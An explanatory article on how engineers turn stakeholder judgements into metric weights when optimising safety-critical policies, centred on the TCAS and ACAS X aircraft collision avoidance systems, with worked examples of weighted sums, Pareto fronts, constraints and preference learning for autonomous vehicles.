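# Setting metric weights from stakeholder preferences when optimising safety-critical policies

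## What is being traded off, and why must someone choose the weights?

Engineers often design automated safety systems by policy search, in which a computer generates many candidate policies and scores each one in simulation. A policy is a rule that fixes what the system does in every possible situation. The score has to combine several metrics, which are measured outcomes such as the rate of collisions or the rate of unnecessary alerts, and each metric has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts. Simulation can't determine the weights, because how many extra alerts a prevented collision is worth is a matter of judgement. That judgement belongs to the stakeholders, meaning the regulators, pilots, manufacturers and others who answer for the system or have to live with it. Structured procedures for drawing out people's preferences are called elicitation.

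Much of the practical evidence comes from one system, the software that tells airline pilots how to avoid another aircraft at the last moment.

### TCAS and its successor

For the first half-century of flight, aircraft avoided each other mostly because the sky was large and nearly empty. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, US authorities began work on a last-resort system that could guide pilots when air traffic control did not. That work eventually led to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), developed in the 1980s. TCAS is compulsory on commercial aircraft with more than thirty seats or a maximum takeoff weight above 33,000 pounds, according to Smith (2013), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

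TCAS first gives a traffic alert, which only warns the crew that another aircraft is close. If the danger becomes imminent, it issues a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. The RA is meant to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Actual collisions are so rare that designers count NMACs instead.

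The logic of TCAS is a large collection of hand-written rules, based mainly on an estimate of the time until the two aircraft are closest. That estimate gives too little protection when aircraft close on each other slowly, so TCAS then falls back on fixed distances, for example 0.2 nautical miles when the aircraft is below 2,350 feet above the ground. The rules have performed very well on the whole, but their designers could not foresee every encounter. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS instructed a Russian airliner to climb while the controller told it to descend. The crew followed the controller and hit a Boeing 757. Engineers have since corrected the fault this exposed in the rules. However, Lepird (2015) points out in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, an MIT master's thesis, that there is no guarantee the rules are free of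 other faults, because nobody can list all possible encounters in advance.

Rigid rules also cause unnecessary alarms. Some airports land aircraft side by side on parallel runways that can be as little as 700 feet apart, so two aircraft fly close together on purpose. Smith reports that such approaches accounted for 13% of the RAs in busy US regions between October 2010 and March 2011, and for 92.6% of those around San Francisco. Pilots often respond by switching TCAS to a mode that gives traffic alerts but no RAs.

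Needless alerts are a safety problem as well as an inconvenience. Pilots who hear too many may come to distrust the system and ignore a genuine alert, or hesitate over it. A pilot who obeys a needless RA may also manoeuvre into an aircraft that was no threat before. Simulation counts the collisions that an RA causes, but Smith's simulated pilots always begin to respond five seconds after the first RA, however many false ones they might have heard before. The simulated NMAC rate therefore leaves out the loss of trust, which can be accounted for only through the weight that people put on alerts.

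The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), the successor to TCAS, replaces the hand-written rules with a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a set of numerical costs. The ACAS Xa variant directly replaces TCAS on airliners, while ACAS Xo, the subject of Smith's thesis, handles special operations such as parallel approaches. ACAS Xa is now in service. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, it is replacing TCAS II, the fielded version of TCAS, as airlines renew their avionics. The Federation adds that the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts ACAS Xa and that it has been approved for European airspace since March 2025. The version of the ALERT Act that US House committees passed in March 2026 would require airliners to upgrade straight to ACAS Xa (AIN, 2026). *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that by mid-November, House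 and Senate leaders had reached only an agreement in principle on the civil provisions of their rival bills.

### How costs produce a policy

ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a situation in which a person or software acts repeatedly and the outcomes depend partly on chance. The description specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward or cost for each action in each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the encounter got there.

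In the version that Lepird describes, the state consists of five numbers: the relative altitude of the two aircraft, the vertical rate of each, the advisory now in force, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The actions are the possible advisories, including no advisory. If the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart in altitude when they lose horizontal separation, the model applies a large penalty for an NMAC. It applies a small penalty for each alert and an especially harsh one for a reversal, such as telling a pilot to climb five seconds after telling them to descend. These and dozens of other penalties and rewards are the cost parameters.

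A method called dynamic programming turns the cost parameters into a policy. It works backwards. With no time left, the outcome of each state is plain: there is an NMAC or there isn't. One second earlier, the computer can look at each action, work out the probabilities of the states it leads to, and pick the action with the lowest expected cost. It then does the same for the second before that, using the values it has just found. In symbols, the lowest expected cost from a state $s$ onwards is

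$$V(s) = \min_a \Big[\, c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of action $a$, and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. The action that achieves the minimum in each state is the policy. All this happens before any flight. The aircraft carries the finished look-up table and consults it at every time step.

A one-step example with made-up numbers shows how the costs determine the policy's choice. Suppose an NMAC costs 1 and an alert costs 0.005. If staying silent carries a 2% chance of an NMAC and an alert halves that chance, silence has an expected cost of 0.020 and an alert 0.015, so the policy is to alert. Raising the alert cost to 0.02 brings the expected cost of alerting to 0.030, so the policy stays silent in the same situation.

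(Altimeters and radar are noisy, so the real system never knows the state exactly. It is, strictly, a *partially observable* Markov decision process. ACAS X solves it approximately, by averaging the costs of each action over the states the aircraft might be in, weighted by how probable each one is.)

### Cost parameters are not metric weights

The model already contains a penalty for an alert and a penalty for an NMAC, but asking experts for those values directly would not be enough to set them.

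Nobody can tell from the cost parameters how the resulting policy will perform. Smith varied eight design parameters of ACAS Xo and recorded the effect of each on two metrics. The *risk ratio* is the number of NMACs with the system divided by the number without it, and the *nuisance alert rate* is the share of harmless encounters in which the system alerts. Lowering the alert cost reduced the risk ratio by 0.064 on average and raised the nuisance alert rate by 0.305. Both effects were in the expected direction, but the standard deviation of the first was 0.056, nearly as large as the effect itself. The safety gained by lowering the alert cost therefore depends heavily on the other parameters.

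Some of the parameters don't reflect anyone's preferences, such as the horizontal distance at which the model counts a conflict. Smith let the search vary this distance between 200 and 400 feet, because a false definition inside the model might produce better alerts. The metric still counted NMACs at the official 500 feet.

Cost parameters and metric weights are used at different places in the process. A cost parameter is part of the decision model, and the search varies it to generate different policies. A metric weight is part of the formula that grades a policy after simulation. The two are easy to confuse because their names are similar. In Smith's work, the *cost of alerting* was a cost parameter that the search varied between 0.0025 and 0.005, while the *weight on the nuisance alert rate* was a metric weight that stayed at 0.05 for the whole search. An expert who says that the system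 alerts too often is commenting on a metric, and the search then determines which cost parameters to change and by how much.

Changing the cost parameters requires a new policy and a new simulation. New weights can be used to regrade every policy already in the archive at once, because the simulations recorded each metric separately. But regrading can't add the policies that the search would have tried if it had used those weights from the start.

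### One round of the search

The relation between cost parameters and performance is highly nonconvex, meaning that the surface has many separate dips, and a method that only moves downhill will often stop in the wrong one. Methods that can handle such surfaces, such as genetic algorithms, try very large numbers of candidates, and here each evaluation is slow. Lepird's thesis reports that evaluating a single setting takes about 20 minutes on 512 high-performance computing nodes, and elsewhere gives the time as 25 minutes. At 25 minutes per evaluation, a genetic algorithm with a modest population of 100 would need nearly three months on that machine to run the 5,000 evaluations in 50 generations.

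Smith and Lepird therefore both used a surrogate model, a statistical approximation of the simulator that takes little compute, to choose what to simulate next. Smith began with the five cost and design parameters he had kept after his screening study. He picked 40 settings spread evenly over their ranges, computed the policy for each and simulated it on 100,000 encounters drawn from recorded approaches. This gave each policy a score, after which the search rounds could begin.

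First, the computer fits the surrogate to all the scores so far. Both theses use a Kriging model, which predicts the score of an untried setting from the settings already simulated, with nearer ones counting for more. It also gives a standard error for each prediction, which is zero at settings already simulated, because their scores are known, and grows with distance from the data.

Next comes the choice of a candidate. One could take the setting with the best predicted score, but this tends to get stuck polishing a mediocre solution. One could instead take the setting about which the model is most uncertain, and build an excellent map without ever using it. Expected improvement strikes a balance. If a low score is good, $y_{\min}$ is the best score found so far, $\hat y$ the prediction for a candidate and $s$ its standard error, then

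$$\mathrm{EI} = (y_{\min} - \hat y)\,\Phi(z) + s\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{y_{\min} - \hat y}{s}$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal curve. Say the best score so far is 0.10. Candidate A has a predicted score of 0.09 with a standard error of 0.005, so it is about 98% likely to be an improvement, though a small one. Candidate B has a predicted score of 0.11, worse than what is already in hand, but with a standard error of 0.05. Its chance of improving is only 42%. Yet its expected improvement is 0.015 against 0.010 for A, because if B does turn out well it may turn out very well. The search simulates B.

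The computer then solves the decision model for the chosen setting, simulates the policy, adds the result to the data and refits the surrogate. Smith ran 80 such rounds after the initial 40 settings, for a total of 120 evaluations instead of several thousand. In simulation, the tuned version of ACAS Xo beat TCAS on both safety and alerting.

### Why there has to be a single score

Expected improvement is calculated relative to the best score so far. With a single metric, the data show which policy scored best, but with two there may be no single best policy. If one policy has fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs) and another has fewer alerts, the data alone can't be used to rank them, so someone must choose how much weight to give each metric.

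A policy is on the Pareto front if no other available policy improves on it in one metric without getting worse in another. Designers can discard any policy off the front without asking stakeholders for their preferences, because some other policy is at least as good in every metric and better in at least one. In the simulations, TCAS was off the front because ACAS X alerted less and prevented more collisions. Preferring ACAS X on those two metrics therefore didn't require deciding how much each one matters. Choosing between two versions of ACAS X that are both on the front does require that decision.

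A utility function settles such choices by combining all the metrics into one score. Smith's was about as simple as it can be:

$$\text{score} = 0.95 \times \text{risk ratio} + 0.05 \times \text{nuisance alert rate}$$

Both metrics measure something bad, so a low score is good. Take two invented policies on the front:

| | Risk ratio | Nuisance alert rate | Score at 0.95 / 0.05 | Score at 0.90 / 0.10 |
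|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.0675 | 0.085 |
| Policy B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.081 | 0.082 |

With Smith's weights, the cautious policy A wins. If 0.05 of the weight moves from safety to alerts, B wins, although it allows 60% more NMACs. Smith tried both pairs of weights, and neither looks absurd. Lepird makes the same point about ACAS X in general, observing that many values for the trade-off ratio may look appropriate and that the search may return drastically different policies depending on which one the designer picks.

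With only two metrics, it is often better to compute the whole front and show it to the stakeholders than to choose weights. Lepird did this for one part of ACAS X, the traffic alerts, using a custom genetic algorithm. The front exposed a weakness in the alert logic, and repairing it improved every metric he was tracking for that part. But the number of policies needed to trace the front grows exponentially with the number of metrics. If ten policies are enough for two metrics, a comparable picture for six takes about 100,000. At 20 minutes each, that is almost four years of computing, even if every simulated policy lands on the front, and most won't. Lepird's main optimisation of ACAS X, which used stakeholders' comparisons, had twelve metrics.

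A search under this kind of budget explores only a small part of the front, and the weights determine which part. If the weights misrepresent the stakeholders' preferences, the policy they would have wanted may never be simulated, so it won't be among the finished candidates to choose from. Smith settled on 0.95 and 0.05 after trying five other pairs, and checked the result against a subjective ranking of the policies by hand. He mentions formal methods for eliciting weights from users, but leaves them out of scope.

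## What does a weight mean, and when should safety be a limit instead?

Smith's weights of 0.95 and 0.05 mean that a change of 0.01 in the risk ratio counts as much as a change of 0.19 in the nuisance alert rate. This is narrower than saying that safety matters nineteen times as much as avoiding nuisance alerts, because the same weights would have represented a very different judgement if Smith had measured risk as NMACs per encounter.

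### A weight is an exchange rate

Take two invented policies, with both rates measured per encounter and lower values better:

| | NMAC rate | Alert rate | NMAC rate ÷ 0.00006 | Alert rate ÷ 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.00005 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| Policy B | 0.00007 | 0.32 | 1.17 | 0.80 |

Adding up the raw rates would be useless. The alert rates are thousands of times larger than the NMAC rates, so B wins unless safety gets about 99.99% of the weight. The usual remedy is to divide each metric by a reference value. Here the reference values are targets of 0.00006 NMACs and 0.40 alerts per encounter, and the last two columns show the resulting ratios. If $w$ is the weight on safety, then

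$$\text{score} = w \times \frac{\text{NMAC rate}}{0.00006} + (1-w) \times \frac{\text{alert rate}}{0.40}$$

With $w = 0.9$, A scores better, at 0.87 against 1.13 for B. With $w = 0.5$, B scores better, at 0.98 against 1.02 for A. The better option changes from B to A as $w$ rises past about 0.545.

Now suppose someone raises the alert target to 0.80 and keeps both weights at 0.5. The policies perform as before, but A wins again, 0.72 to 0.78.

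To see why, it helps to convert the weights into a price. The number of alerts that count as much as one NMAC is

$$\frac{w / 0.00006}{(1-w) / \text{alert target}}$$

With equal weights and the original targets, one NMAC counts as much as about 6,700 alerts. Moving from A to B saves 0.16 alerts per encounter and adds 0.00002 NMACs, which is 8,000 alerts saved for each extra NMAC. That is more than 6,700, so B wins. If the alert target is doubled, one NMAC counts as much as about 13,300 alerts, so A wins. At $w = 0.9$ and the original targets, one NMAC counts as much as 60,000 alerts.

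The ranking depends only on this trade-off rate. An expert who gives safety a weight of 0.5 without knowing the targets hasn't expressed a preference between A and B. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), a paper on self-driving cars, recommends putting all objectives on one scale to make the weights more transparent. This makes them easier to read, but choosing the scale is also part of the judgement.

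Small errors in a weight often do no harm. Every safety weight from 0.55 to 1 selects A. *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning* (Wilde, 2020) shows that a mobile robot's planned path may also stay the same over a range of weights. Precision matters near a weight where the selected policy changes, but nobody knows where those weights are until the search has found the policies on either side.

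Weights can also hide a price that nobody would accept if they saw it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a way to expose it in reinforcement learning, where software learns a policy by trial and error and a reward function does the job of the utility function. The test uses three trips: the car stays parked, it reaches its destination, or it crashes halfway. One then calculates the chance of success $p$ at which driving and staying parked have equal value:

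$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Say a designer gives 10 points for success, −90 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. Then $p$ is 0.9, or nine successful trips for every crash. If a trip is 10 km long, a car that crashes every 95 km scores as well as one that stays parked, even though the penalty for a crash is nine times the reward for success.

Nine published reward functions gave enough detail for the calculation. Seven of them score the crash above staying parked, so they fail before the question of price even comes up. None of the nine demands safer driving than the paper's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, and the most cautious would accept a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine comes from a racing video game, which the paper exempts from real-world standards.)

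### Policies that no weights select

A third policy, C, has an NMAC rate of 0.000063 and an alert rate of 0.42. It exceeds both targets by 5%, while A exceeds the alert target by 20% and B exceeds the safety target by 17%. Neither A nor B beats C on both metrics, so C is on the Pareto front, and many people would find it a sensible compromise.

No weights will select C. Both of its ratios are 1.05, so it scores 1.05 whatever the weights are. A scores 1.00 or less whenever the safety weight is at least 0.545, and B does whenever that weight is at most 0.545, so one of them always beats C.

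Changing the targets doesn't help, because the number of alerts that one NMAC is worth stays fixed. C has 0.000013 more NMACs than A but 0.06 fewer alerts, so choosing it over A makes sense only if an NMAC is worth less than about 4,600 alerts. B has 0.10 fewer alerts than C but 0.000007 more NMACs, so choosing C over B makes sense only if an NMAC is worth more than about 14,300 alerts, and no single value meets both conditions.

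On a graph with one metric on each axis, C lies in a dent in the front, on the worse side of the straight line from A to B. Whatever the weights, A or B scores better than C, so a weighted sum never selects C. In the standard terms, which *ParetoChat* (2026) uses, A and B are *supported* points and C is *unsupported*. Dents can't occur if the achievable outcomes, together with everything worse than them, form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points of the set stays inside it. A theorem in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) shows that every point on the front is then optimal for some choice of weights. Many engineering problems don't meet this condition.

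In *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, Frommann (2026) tried 99 weights, from 0.01 to 0.99, on a front that bulges away from the ideal point along its whole length. Every weight selected one of the two extremes, where one metric is perfect and the other is as bad as possible. The balanced compromise, which scores about 0.56 on both metrics (lower is better), was never selected. On this front, a safety weight of 0.49 gives one extreme and 0.51 gives the other, so a tiny error in eliciting the weight would reverse the outcome.

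Choosing between policies at random, however, fills in the dents. If a system could toss a fair coin between A and B at the start of each encounter, it would average 0.00006 NMACs and 0.40 alerts, which beats C on both metrics. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy when policies can be randomised, but can miss some when policies must be deterministic. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that the front lies on the surface of a solid with flat faces, where the corners are deterministic policies and the points between them are mixtures. ACAS X uses a fixed look-up table, and the search considers only the policies that some setting of the cost parameters can produce, so its front may still have dents.

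Whether it matters that a weighted sum misses C depends on what the stakeholders care about. If each NMAC is as bad as the last and each alert as annoying as the last, constant weights are correct, and C is a worse choice than A or B. But the harm from alerts may well not be proportional to their number. If pilots tolerate alerts up to some level and then start to ignore them, each additional alert should count for more as the alert rate rises, and a weighted sum of the raw rates is the wrong formula.

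### Limits, priorities and goals

Other methods avoid a fixed price, and they don't all choose the same policy:

| Method | Setting | Choice among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.9 on safety | A |
| Weighted sum | 0.5 on safety | B |
| Limit on NMACs, then fewest alerts | at most 0.000065 | C |
| Limit on NMACs, then fewest alerts | at most 0.00006 | A |
| Strict priority | safety first | A |
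| Smallest worst ratio to target | original targets | C |

The *epsilon-constraint method* optimises one metric and sets a limit on each of the others. With two metrics, a designer might allow at most 0.000065 NMACs per encounter and look for the lowest alert rate. *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) notes that varying the limits can also reveal the dented parts of a front, though this takes more computation than a weighted sum. A regulator can also read a limit and check whether a policy meets it.

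*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, adds that sometimes no penalty can replace a limit. In its example, every penalty leads to a solution that either breaks the limit or stays further within it than required and needlessly sacrifices performance. The same happens with the three policies. With a limit of 0.000065, a weighted sum can select either B, which breaks the limit, or A, which is safer than required and alerts more than C.

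A limit may be so strict that no policy can meet it, and a designer may not find this out until after months of simulation. Safety improvements beyond the limit also don't count towards a policy's score. With a limit of 0.000065 NMACs, a policy at exactly that rate would be chosen over one at 0.00005 if it gave even slightly fewer alerts, while a policy at 0.0000651 would be rejected however few alerts it gave.

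People also set limits without knowing how much those limits reduce performance. Wilde asked users to specify traffic rules for a mobile robot, such as roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. He then showed them the path that obeyed all their rules next to a faster one that might break some of them. Nearly all the users accepted alternatives, and the robots' performance improved substantially. These users had little experience of robots, and breaking a slow zone is much less serious than an NMAC. Still, if people readily give up a limit once they see how it affects performance, it probably wasn't a limit in the first place. *Optimization Toolbox*, a software manual, warns that hard constraints rarely express adequately what designers want.

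Under *strict priority*, also called lexicographic ordering, the safest policy ranks first and alert rates only break ties. Designers then don't have to decide how many alerts an NMAC is worth. But exact ties almost never happen, so the alert rate would hardly ever count. A policy with an NMAC rate of 0.00005 and an alert in every encounter would rank above one with a rate of 0.0000501 and almost no alerts. The ranking would also depend heavily on chance. In 100,000 simulated encounters, policy A would have about five NMACs and policy B about seven, a difference that could easily be random. Designers can treat small differences as ties, but to choose how small, they again have to decide how much safety to give up for fewer alerts.

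*Balancing Progress and Safety* ranks a self-driving car's objectives by importance and gives the more important ones larger weights. It warns against giving progress the lowest weight, because the car may then learn never to move.

With *distance to a goal*, the designers set an ideal or target value for each metric and look for the policy that comes closest. One version, the Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) method, considers only the largest weighted shortfall. The worst ratios for A, B and C are 1.20, 1.17 and 1.05, so C is best. By varying the weights in this method, Frommann reached almost every region of his badly shaped front. He also tested a method that rates each metric's desirability from 0 to 1 and multiplies the ratings, with the weights as exponents. If any metric is at its worst possible value, the product is zero, so an excellent alert rate could never make up for the worst possible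 safety.

Distance to a goal still depends on the scale. With the alert target at 0.80, the worst ratio for A falls to 0.83, and A wins. Even a large improvement in a metric that isn't currently the worst barely changes the score. Frommann points out that the weights in the Chebyshev version rescale the distances and don't correspond to any simple engineering preference, so they are no easier to elicit than the weights in a sum.

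### Drawing the front first

The remaining alternative is to find the whole front and let people choose from it. The easiest way seems to be running a weighted search many times with different weights. Lepird gives two reasons against it. Nobody knows in advance how much to change the weights, so the policies may come out nearly identical or leave large gaps between them. Each run also wastes time moving away from policies that are bad on every metric.

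For the traffic alerts of ACAS X, he instead used a genetic algorithm that needs no weights, the second Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm (NSGA-II). It starts with a population of candidates and gives rank 0 to those that no other candidate beats on all metrics. It then applies the same test to the remaining candidates to find rank 1, and continues until it has enough parents for the next generation. If the last rank contains too many candidates, the algorithm keeps those whose removal would leave the largest gaps in the front. It then combines the parents' parameters to make new candidates.

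Lepird tracked four metrics: the number of traffic alerts, the number of *surprise RAs* (those without a traffic alert at least six seconds earlier), the number of alerts that switch off and then on again, and the average alert duration. He could evaluate thousands of candidate rules because his simulated pilots ignored traffic alerts and responded only to RAs, so changing the alert rule never changed the flight paths. He could simulate the encounters once, save the costs that ACAS X had calculated at each second, and apply each new alert rule to the saved data. Safety experts at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) confirmed that the metrics depended little on how pilots responded to traffic alerts. Processing 100,000 encounters this way took 1.67 seconds on one machine, compared with about three minutes on a 64-node cluster. The first two metrics depended on only two of the rule's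 three thresholds, so he could optimise those thresholds first and adjust the third afterwards.

A run of 50 generations with 100 parents took about 40 minutes. It showed that ACAS X could match TCAS on traffic alerts only by tripling the surprise RAs, and on surprise RAs only by doubling the traffic alerts. A week-long exhaustive search gave similar results, which ruled out the optimisation algorithm as the cause.

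Lepird then plotted what the system did at each altitude difference and time to closest approach. The plot showed a gap in the traffic alerts about 25 seconds before two aircraft at the same altitude would meet. The rule issued an alert only if the value of staying silent was low and some RA was nearly as good as silence. When two aircraft are level, it can be sensible to delay an RA for a few seconds until it is clear which one should climb. Every RA scores poorly during that delay, so the second condition failed and blocked the traffic alert, although an RA was certain to follow. The plot also showed strips of needless alerts about 600 feet above and below the aircraft.

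He changed AND to OR. This filled the hole, and unexpectedly it removed the strips as well. When he ran NSGA-II again, the new front included policies that beat TCAS on both traffic alerts and surprise RAs. FAA experts chose a policy from that front, and Lepird adjusted the remaining threshold by hand. The final comparison was:

| | TCAS | ACAS X after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic alerts | 1,224 | 1,056 |
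| Surprise RAs | 13 | 13 |
| Alerts that switch off and on again | 31 | 11 |
| Average alert duration (seconds) | 24.33 | 22.86 |

He calls this an across-the-board improvement, though the new rule only tied on surprise RAs. The metrics are also based on the assumption that fewer traffic alerts are always better, and he acknowledges that pilots may want some of the alerts the new rule omits.

A weighted search over the same three thresholds would have returned the best policy that the AND rule allowed. If people had disliked it, they might well have blamed the weights and tried others, though no weights could have solved the problem. Because they could see the whole front, they could tell that every available policy was poor and that the rule itself had to change. This is a strong argument for drawing the front whenever that is feasible. It was feasible here because replaying saved data took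 little compute and only two metrics needed a full search, but it wasn't feasible for ACAS X as a whole.

### Learning preferences while keeping safety rules

Some rules are absolute, such as stopping at a stop sign. People may still have preferences about how a car obeys them, such as how early it brakes. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that learns these preferences without ever ranking a car that breaks a rule above one that obeys it.

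They write the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time, such as "the speed always stays below the limit" or "the car eventually stops before the line". The logic also defines *robustness*, the margin by which a drive satisfies a rule. It is positive if the drive obeys the rule and negative if the drive breaks it. If a rule combines two conditions, its robustness is the smaller of their margins when both must hold and the larger when either is enough. For "always", it is the smallest margin over time, and for "eventually", the largest.

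The weighted version multiplies each margin by a positive weight before taking the smaller or larger value. Suppose a car must stay under a speed limit and stop short of a crossing. Drive 1 has margins of 1 metre per second and 4 metres, and drive 2 has margins of 3 metres per second and 2 metres. Without weights, the robustness is 1 for drive 1 and 2 for drive 2, so drive 2 ranks higher. With weights of 1 on speed and 0.2 on distance, the robustness is 0.8 for drive 1 and 0.4 for drive 2, so the order reverses. Drive 3 exceeds the speed limit by 0.5 metres per second but stops 10 metres short of the crossing. Its robustness is negative under any positive weights, because a positive weight can't change the sign of a margin. Stakeholders' answers therefore can't lead to weights that rank drive 3 above the other two.

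To find the weights, Karagulle and colleagues ask people which of two drives they prefer, then try 1,000 random sets of weights and keep the set that agrees with the most answers. They tested this method on a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing, with eight participants for each and fifty pairs of rule-abiding drives. On held-out pairs, the learned weights predicted participants' choices 77.0% of the time at the stop sign and 91.4% at the crossing. Two standard methods reached 75.7% and 76.7% at the stop sign, and 88.4% and 88.7% at the crossing. With so few people, these differences are too small to show that any method predicts better.

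The difference in safety was much larger. Using one participant's answers about the stop sign, the researchers tested whether each model chose a drive that obeyed the rule over one that broke it. Their own method chose the lawful drive every time, as its mathematics guarantees, while the standard methods did so in only 40% and 31% of cases. The low figures are more informative than the 100%, because they show that a model trained only on good behaviour may learn nothing about avoiding bad behaviour. When the training data included rule-breaking drives, the standard methods' scores rose to 87% and 100%, but without any guarantee for new cases.

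The guarantee covers only written rules, and Karagulle and colleagues had not yet built a controller from the learned weights. It also works best for rules that a system can obey every time. A collision avoidance system could follow a rule such as "never reverse an instruction within five seconds", but it can't rule out an NMAC, because pilots respond late and other aircraft turn unexpectedly. Every policy has some probability of an NMAC, and people still have to decide how low that probability must be.

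### Should safety ever be traded?

Many people will object to any exchange rate between collisions and needless alerts. A mid-air collision can kill hundreds of people, while a needless alert takes some of a crew's attention. They will argue that no number of small annoyances should count as much as a collision, and that a formula that allows this permits designers to trade safety for convenience.

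The usual reply is that every usable system already makes this trade. According to Lepird, optimising ACAS X for NMACs alone would produce a system that alerts pilots too often to be useful. Anyone who approves a version that alerts less often accepts some NMACs that more alerts would have prevented in the simulator. A limit involves the same trade, since someone had to choose 0.000065 over 0.00006, but it leaves the exchange rate between NMACs and alerts unstated.

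Reducing alerts can sometimes improve safety, so that no trade between the two is needed. *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2019) simulated crowded drone traffic and counted a near mid-air collision (NMAC) whenever two aircraft came within 150 metres of each other. One cautious system, which gave priority to the most threatening aircraft nearby, worked well in lighter traffic. In the densest traffic it had 92 NMACs per 1,000 flight hours, compared with 86 when the aircraft had no avoidance system. Its constant manoeuvres stretched the average route to 7.7 times the direct distance, which brought the aircraft into the path of more traffic. A version with a learned correction, which alerted less readily, had 17 NMACs per 1,000 flight hours and routes 1.6 times the direct distance. Even someone who refuses to give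 up any safety for fewer alerts should therefore prefer the less sensitive system.

The reply shows that designers need an exchange rate between safety and other metrics, but that does not mean they should be free to make every trade it allows. In a weighted sum, a large enough reduction in alerts will outweigh any loss of safety, and as the driving rewards show, people can publish an exchange rate without noticing how little weight it gives to safety. A limit set in advance rules out the worst of these trades, however large the gain on other metrics. ACAS X had such a limit, since it had to match TCAS on every metric, but choosing among the versions that met it still required an exchange rate.

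## How do experts' spoken and numerical judgements become weights?

Experts usually describe what is wrong with a system before they give any numerical judgements. A pilot may complain that the alerts change direction too often, or an air traffic official may complain that the alerts move aircraft off their assigned altitudes. Engineers can respond by changing the cost parameters directly, as the developers of ACAS X did at first, or they can ask for numerical judgements and calculate metric weights from them.

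### Nine rounds of complaints

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes fifteen months of tuning at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The team produced nine versions of the logic to prepare for a flight test in August 2013, and judged each version on three groups of metrics. The safety group centred on the risk ratio. Operational suitability covered disturbance to normal traffic, such as alerts in harmless encounters and alerts that require a large change of vertical rate. Pilot acceptability covered events that might confuse crews or make them distrust the system, including reversals and *altitude crossings*, in which the system tells a pilot to climb or descend through the other aircraft's altitude.

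Each round began with simulation. For safety, the team generated millions of encounters from a statistical model of US radar recordings. For the other two groups, it replayed more than 100,000 real TCAS encounters from 21 busy terminal areas. Over the nine rounds, reviewers also examined hundreds of encounters one by one. They listed where the logic was acceptable and where it was deficient, described the behaviour they wanted instead, ranked these requests and passed them to the engineers. The engineers looked for the cost parameter that controlled each behaviour and changed it, by hand or with an automated search. If no existing parameter could produce the requested behaviour, they added one.

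The complaint about reversals went through all these steps. The first version reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds, which would have given the pilot a burst of contradictory instructions without resolving the encounter. The reviewers first had to decide which reversals were faults. They accepted a reversal only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred after the first advisory and made it unsafe. Otherwise, they thought the system should have chosen a better first advisory. The engineers then raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty infinite for any further reversal in the same encounter.

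A higher reversal cost also affects the first advisory, because dynamic programming takes later costs into account. In a made-up example, an immediate advisory has a 30% chance of needing a reversal, while waiting two seconds cuts that chance to 10% but adds 0.004 to the expected cost of an NMAC. If a reversal costs 0.01, advising at once has an expected cost of 0.003 and waiting has one of 0.005, so the policy advises at once. If a reversal costs 0.05, the expected costs are 0.015 and 0.009, so the policy waits. The infinite cost acts as a constraint, which the system can always satisfy.

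The first version issued 54% more altitude crossings than TCAS, and some of its reversals occurred because crossing no longer looked like the best option. Restricting crossings to suitable encounters therefore helped with both the crossings and the reversals.

For a third complaint, the engineers needed a new parameter. The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more instructions to climb or descend, which disrupt a flight most. The engineers raised the penalty for every alert, but this applied equally to mild instructions to level off, so they also added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical rate and the current one. Over the next six versions, milder advisories replaced many of the climbs and descents.

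Holland and colleagues report the final results twice, and the two sets of figures don't always agree:

| Change from TCAS to ACAS X | In the text | In the summary table |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | −59% | −59% |
| All alerts | −50% | −59% |
| Disruptive alerts | −28% | −28% |
| Reversals | −68% | −65% |
| Altitude crossings | −53% | −53% |
| All alerts when levelling off 1,000 feet apart | −55% | −71% |
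| Disruptive alerts when levelling off 1,000 feet apart | −76% | −55% |
| Strengthened alerts | +6% | +6% |

None of the discrepancies changes the direction of a result, but anyone deciding how much safety to give up for fewer alerts would want to know whether alerts fell by 50% or 59%.

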